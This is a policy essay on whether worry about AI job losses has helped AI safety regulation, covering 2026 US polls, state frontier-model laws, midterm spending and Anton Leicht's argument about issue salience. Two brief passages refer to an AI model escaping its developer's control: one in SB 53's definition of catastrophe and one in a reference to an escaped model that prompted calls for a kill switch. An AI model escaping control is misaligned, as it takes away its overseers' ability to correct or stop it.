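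Climate campaigners have predicted disasters that didn't happen on time. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that 48 had passed their date by the end of 2020. They argued that such failures damage the credibility of climate science, but didn't measure whether the public had lost trust. Geoffrey Hinton's record is weak evidence that a forecaster can keep public attention after a failed prediction. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still struggling to recruit radiologists in 2025. His warnings about extinction still make headlines, but he has a Nobel Prize to support his credibility, which few campaigners have.

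Safety groups have more to lose than unions do if their forecasts of job losses prove wrong. People can check those forecasts against the unemployment rate, but they have no way to check a warning about extinction. If a group uses job losses to get people to listen to its warnings about extinction, they may judge those warnings by whether the job forecasts came true.

### Is it honest to start with jobs?

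Some critics think it is misleading to campaign on jobs when one's main concern is extinction. Even if every sentence in a leaflet about layoffs is true, readers may come away with a false belief about why the group wrote it and what it wants. If they had known, they might have asked whether the law it proposes would help them. The weak evidence on layoffs strengthens the objection, because a group that wants to use layoffs as an argument has little reason to examine them closely.

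Defenders reply that both dangers are real and that caring more about one doesn't make the other false. Gulf News' *AI’s human cost cannot wait for a catastrophe* treats job losses and catastrophic risk as different problems with different solutions, neither of which can wait. It is also normal in politics to start with what the listener cares about. A climate campaigner may talk to farmers about drought and to parents about asthma without being expected to rank her motives first.

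The philosopher John Rawls thought it legitimate to argue from other people's convictions rather than one's own, provided the speaker is sincere and open about doing so. By that standard, campaigners may use the jobs message but may not hide their reason for using it. How much that reason matters depends on what they ask people to support. A safety group's fear of extinction hardly affects whether a retraining fund is a good idea. But if the group asks someone to support a ban on superintelligence as a way to protect her job, she would be backing the ban without knowing its main purpose.

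To meet this objection, a group would have to put the disclosure in the same speech or on the same page as the appeal. It could say: "We work mainly on the danger of losing control of AI. We also think it is costing some people work, though nobody knows how many. This bill is mostly about the first problem." It would also have to make clear which claims are forecasts and which are employers' explanations. The sequence that Engagious recommends comes close, because the speaker opens with jobs and turns to catastrophe a few minutes later. Disclosure is harder in advertising. The Alliance's first campaign, in 2025, gave different messages to different political audiences, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. That is common practice, but someone who sees only one of the advertisements can't tell what the others said.

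Some critics would still feel that such a group was exploiting workers' fears for its own ends. The group could answer them by using some of its money and influence to support a measure that helps people who lose their jobs but does nothing for AI safety, such as wage insurance.

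## Has worry about jobs led to regulation of AI?

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, while Americans have grown more worried about AI and work. But the laws deal with catastrophes rather than layoffs, and few voters considered AI a top issue when the laws passed.

### What Americans want from government

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, named job losses as his main concern. He mentioned *The Terminator* and said he could picture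 self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

Pew found in 2026 that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Far fewer fear for their own job, but Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 percent of workers worry technology could make their job obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier. General anxiety about the economy doesn't explain this rise, because worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay hardly changed over the same year (dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*).

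Most voters also want rules for AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the same institute, also reports that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84 percent wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI.

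The last two figures are probably too high. They come from agree-or-disagree statements, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. But support for federal oversight was at least 59 percent in all eight wordings the institute tried, so most voters probably want some. The poll had almost no questions about jobs, so it can't show whether worry about them explains this support.

### Few voters put AI first

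But few people choose AI when a poll makes them pick a single issue. The polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the country's biggest issue from a list. One percent chose AI in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), and 2 percent did in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to say in their own words which issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about, and fewer than 4 percent said AI.

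Nobody seems to have asked these questions again after the events of September, so it is hard to say how much AI's salience rose in the autumn. In two October polls, people rated issues instead. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll with a similar question.

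| Poll (2026) | Question | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | The country's biggest issue | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, July | The country's biggest issue | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew, July | The one issue candidates should talk about | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
| Pew, October | Very important to one's vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for one's vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

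The figures for July and October aren't comparable, because rating an issue as important is different from ranking it first. AI may well have become more important to voters, but it was still far behind the cost of living just before the election. In the final Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 percent of registered voters named living costs as the top issue for their vote, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026).

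Such rankings may hide some of the worry about AI. Someone who fears that software will take her job could reasonably answer "jobs and the economy", as 9 percent did in July. But politicians have to notice this worry before they can respond to it, and few of their advisers had noticed it by spring. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent included AI or data centres, while 93 percent included inflation and living costs.

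AI has one political advantage over climate change, which is that it is a less partisan issue. In Pew Research Center's October poll, 54 percent of Democratic voters and 34 percent of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote, a gap of 20 points, compared with 51 points for environment and climate policy. In July, 51 percent of Americans told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

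### What has passed, and what hasn't

The two kinds of measure have fared very differently.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
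| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| AI tax from Elizabeth Warren and Greg Casar | New federal tax on AI | Proposed |
| Layoff-reporting bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner | Quarterly reports to the federal government on jobs lost to AI | Proposed |
| Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Retraining and other support that AI companies would pay for | Proposed |
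| California's SB 7 | Human review when software disciplines or fires workers | Vetoed in October 2025 |

SB 53 shows how narrow the frontier laws are. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must explain how they would prevent a catastrophe, which the law defines roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model escaping its developer's control. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

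States have mostly responded to job losses by asking employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, and in New York no employer reported any such role in the first year. Workers twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, which would have helped people in Theusch's position, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024.

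### What the sponsors said

The sponsors of the frontier laws mostly pointed to experts and didn't rely on public anger about layoffs. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, and then asked a group of academics to advise on what to do instead. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The findings at the start of the law list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks. In New York, Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate, told TechCrunch in June 2025 that he was alarmed because the people who know AI best consider the risks so likely.

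Forecasts of job losses have influenced the bills on jobs. When Hawley and Warner introduced their bill in November 2025, Hawley cited a prediction that AI could push unemployment up to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, the same figures Amodei had given Axios in May. A concrete warning reached Congress within six months, but it led to a proposal to count layoffs. That is a sensible first step when nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated, but it has little to do with keeping AI under control.

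Respondents to the AP-NORC poll gave human control and protection for workers about the same importance, so the poll doesn't show that people care more about jobs or that legislators are ignoring the public's main concern. People who expect fewer jobs also don't necessarily want a particular law, and many workers see retraining as their own responsibility.

Cost probably explains more of the difference. A safety plan is cheap for a company with billions in revenue. Leading developers had already promised to publish such plans at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A rule about automated firing affects every business that manages staff with software, and someone has to pay for a retraining fund. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later, complaining that it would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools.

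Worry about jobs has brought safety campaigners some allies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members fear that AI will copy their faces and voices, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover" from everyday harms to safety testing, but none of these state laws is a clear example.

### How candidates used AI in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and many of their candidates had campaigned against the AI industry. Most of them talked about data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Opposing data centres was fairly safe, since 61 percent of voters in Pew's October poll disliked politicians who support them nearby and 8 percent liked such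 politicians. Even Republican voters disliked these politicians by about three to one.

Jobs came up more often as part of a wider complaint about billionaires. After the election, Casar said the new House majority must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had a more detailed platform. He supported wage insurance for people who lose work to automation, safety tests for frontier models, and an independent agency to enforce the tests. Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign.

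Some candidates also talked about extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their creations could end humanity. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that several winners mentioned inequality and broad dangers to society that night. Ossoff's remark combines both themes, so a voter who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still resent tech titans for building bunkers.

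### What the money bought

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy itself. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won.

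That gives Leading the Future a success rate of 85 percent, against 59 percent for Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. Competitive races are a better test. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. The side that crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. But much of this was crypto money. The crypto industry spent $64 million against Brown alone, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, so that one Senate race may account for most of the money spent on losing sides.

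Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The group had spent $8 million to defeat him, while Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Other legislators might have learned that writing an AI law can end a career. But the victory also angered people. After OpenAI's own staff protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and the group's one named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

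The money also did not reliably buy support for the industry's position. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the main dispute between the networks as whether federal rules should override state laws (pre-emption). Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governor's race in Florida. Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

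### Did voters reject AI, or Trump?

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. Some evidence supports this. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026).

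But Democrats would probably have done well without the issue. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, prices were rising, and most voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48 percent of people who had voted or planned to vote thought of their ballot as a vote against him. Voters who are angry in general will also tell pollsters that they are angry about data centres.

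One way to measure the effect of campaigning on AI would be to compare Democrats who did so with similar Democrats who didn't, after allowing for how each district voted in 2024. This would be imperfect, because candidates are more likely to attack data centres where voters already hate them. Without such a comparison, the local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters want, since people were voting on the policy itself. But those measures restricted data centres, and there has been no comparable vote on retraining or safety tests.

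Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. If enough of them do, they may act as if they had a mandate on AI, even if the issue did not decide their races.

### Does it help when voters start to care?

In *Seductive Salience*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht disputes most campaigners' assumption that they gain when an issue becomes more important to voters. He argues that AI's effects are too diffuse for most people to trace, so once voters care about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Support for a policy will then rise and fall with the economy. He also expects politicians to fit AI into what they already campaign on. Sanders, for example, has fought corporations for decades and now fights AI companies.

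A law that comes out of this may be roughly what safety advocates wanted but get the details wrong, and Leicht thinks the details matter a great deal for frontier safety. If a heavy-handed law made it too hard to release a powerful model, its developer might use it only internally, where outsiders have less influence over it. He would therefore keep such policies out of public attention for as long as possible and settle them through quiet compromise. He considers the moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez an example of what happens otherwise.

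His advice on jobs is different, because he thinks Congress will never quietly agree to large-scale redistribution and supporters therefore need public pressure. Leicht suggests that they prepare good proposals before the pressure arrives, for instance by persuading politicians to raise corporate income tax generally instead of taxing AI use. His argument is a problem for anyone who wants to use worry about jobs to build support for AI safety regulation. He thinks a jobs campaign can help to win policies on jobs, but may bring frontier safety the kind of attention that leads to bad laws.

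Political scientists have long argued the opposite. Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011, from a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, that business usually wins when the public isn't watching. Legislators then rely on the companies' expertise, and only lobbyists follow the details. Leicht recognises a version of this objection, that AI companies will spend whatever it takes to avoid regulation unless voters force politicians to act. He calls it a rational reaction and urges the industry to compromise before its critics turn to populists for help. He also worries that delaying the public's say harms democracy, but thinks elected officials deserve some time to work out a solution first.

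### The record so far

Some states have passed AI laws while the issue drew little public attention. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026, when 2 percent of voters called AI the country's biggest issue. These laws are fairly precise, as Leicht would hope.

These laws are also weaker than their sponsors wanted, as Culpepper would expect. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final version limits them to $1 million.

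The European Union's experience also counts against leaving AI policy to quiet negotiation. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including software that employers use to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but governments had begun to worry about productivity and competition with the United States and China, and an amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed the rules on workplace software until December 2027. The Act's rules for the most powerful general models had already begun to apply in August 2025. The EU postponed the part of the law that most directly protects people at work, although a survey in 11 countries had found broad support for an AI regulator. Social Europe notes that the Act contains little about AI's wider effects on employment in any case.

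Public attention has had some success since. After the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, Newsom asked state authorities for new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, which is close to the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years earlier. A request for proposals isn't a law, and Newsom may run for president, which gives him his own reasons to look tough on AI. Still, this is the best example so far of public attention moving a politician towards stronger rules for frontier models. That attention came from an escaped model and a warning about extinction, and had little to do with layoffs.

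Leicht's prediction of volatile, imprecise policy fits the data-centre campaign better. Officials imposed pauses quickly, and Texas dropped one within weeks of the election. But voters may be less attached to crude measures than he fears. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent would ban local data centres if the only alternative was building them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers, such as retraining. A politician who offered the more precise policy might not lose many votes.

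Leicht's strongest argument is that public attention is more effective at blocking laws than at getting them passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after objections from people who agreed on little else, including country musicians in Nashville and activists worried about extinction. A new federal safety law would need 60 votes in the Senate and probably the signature of Trump, who has rejected new guardrails. For the next two years, voters' worries about AI may therefore do more to protect state laws than to add a federal one. Only 16 percent of likely voters want Congress to bar states from regulating AI.
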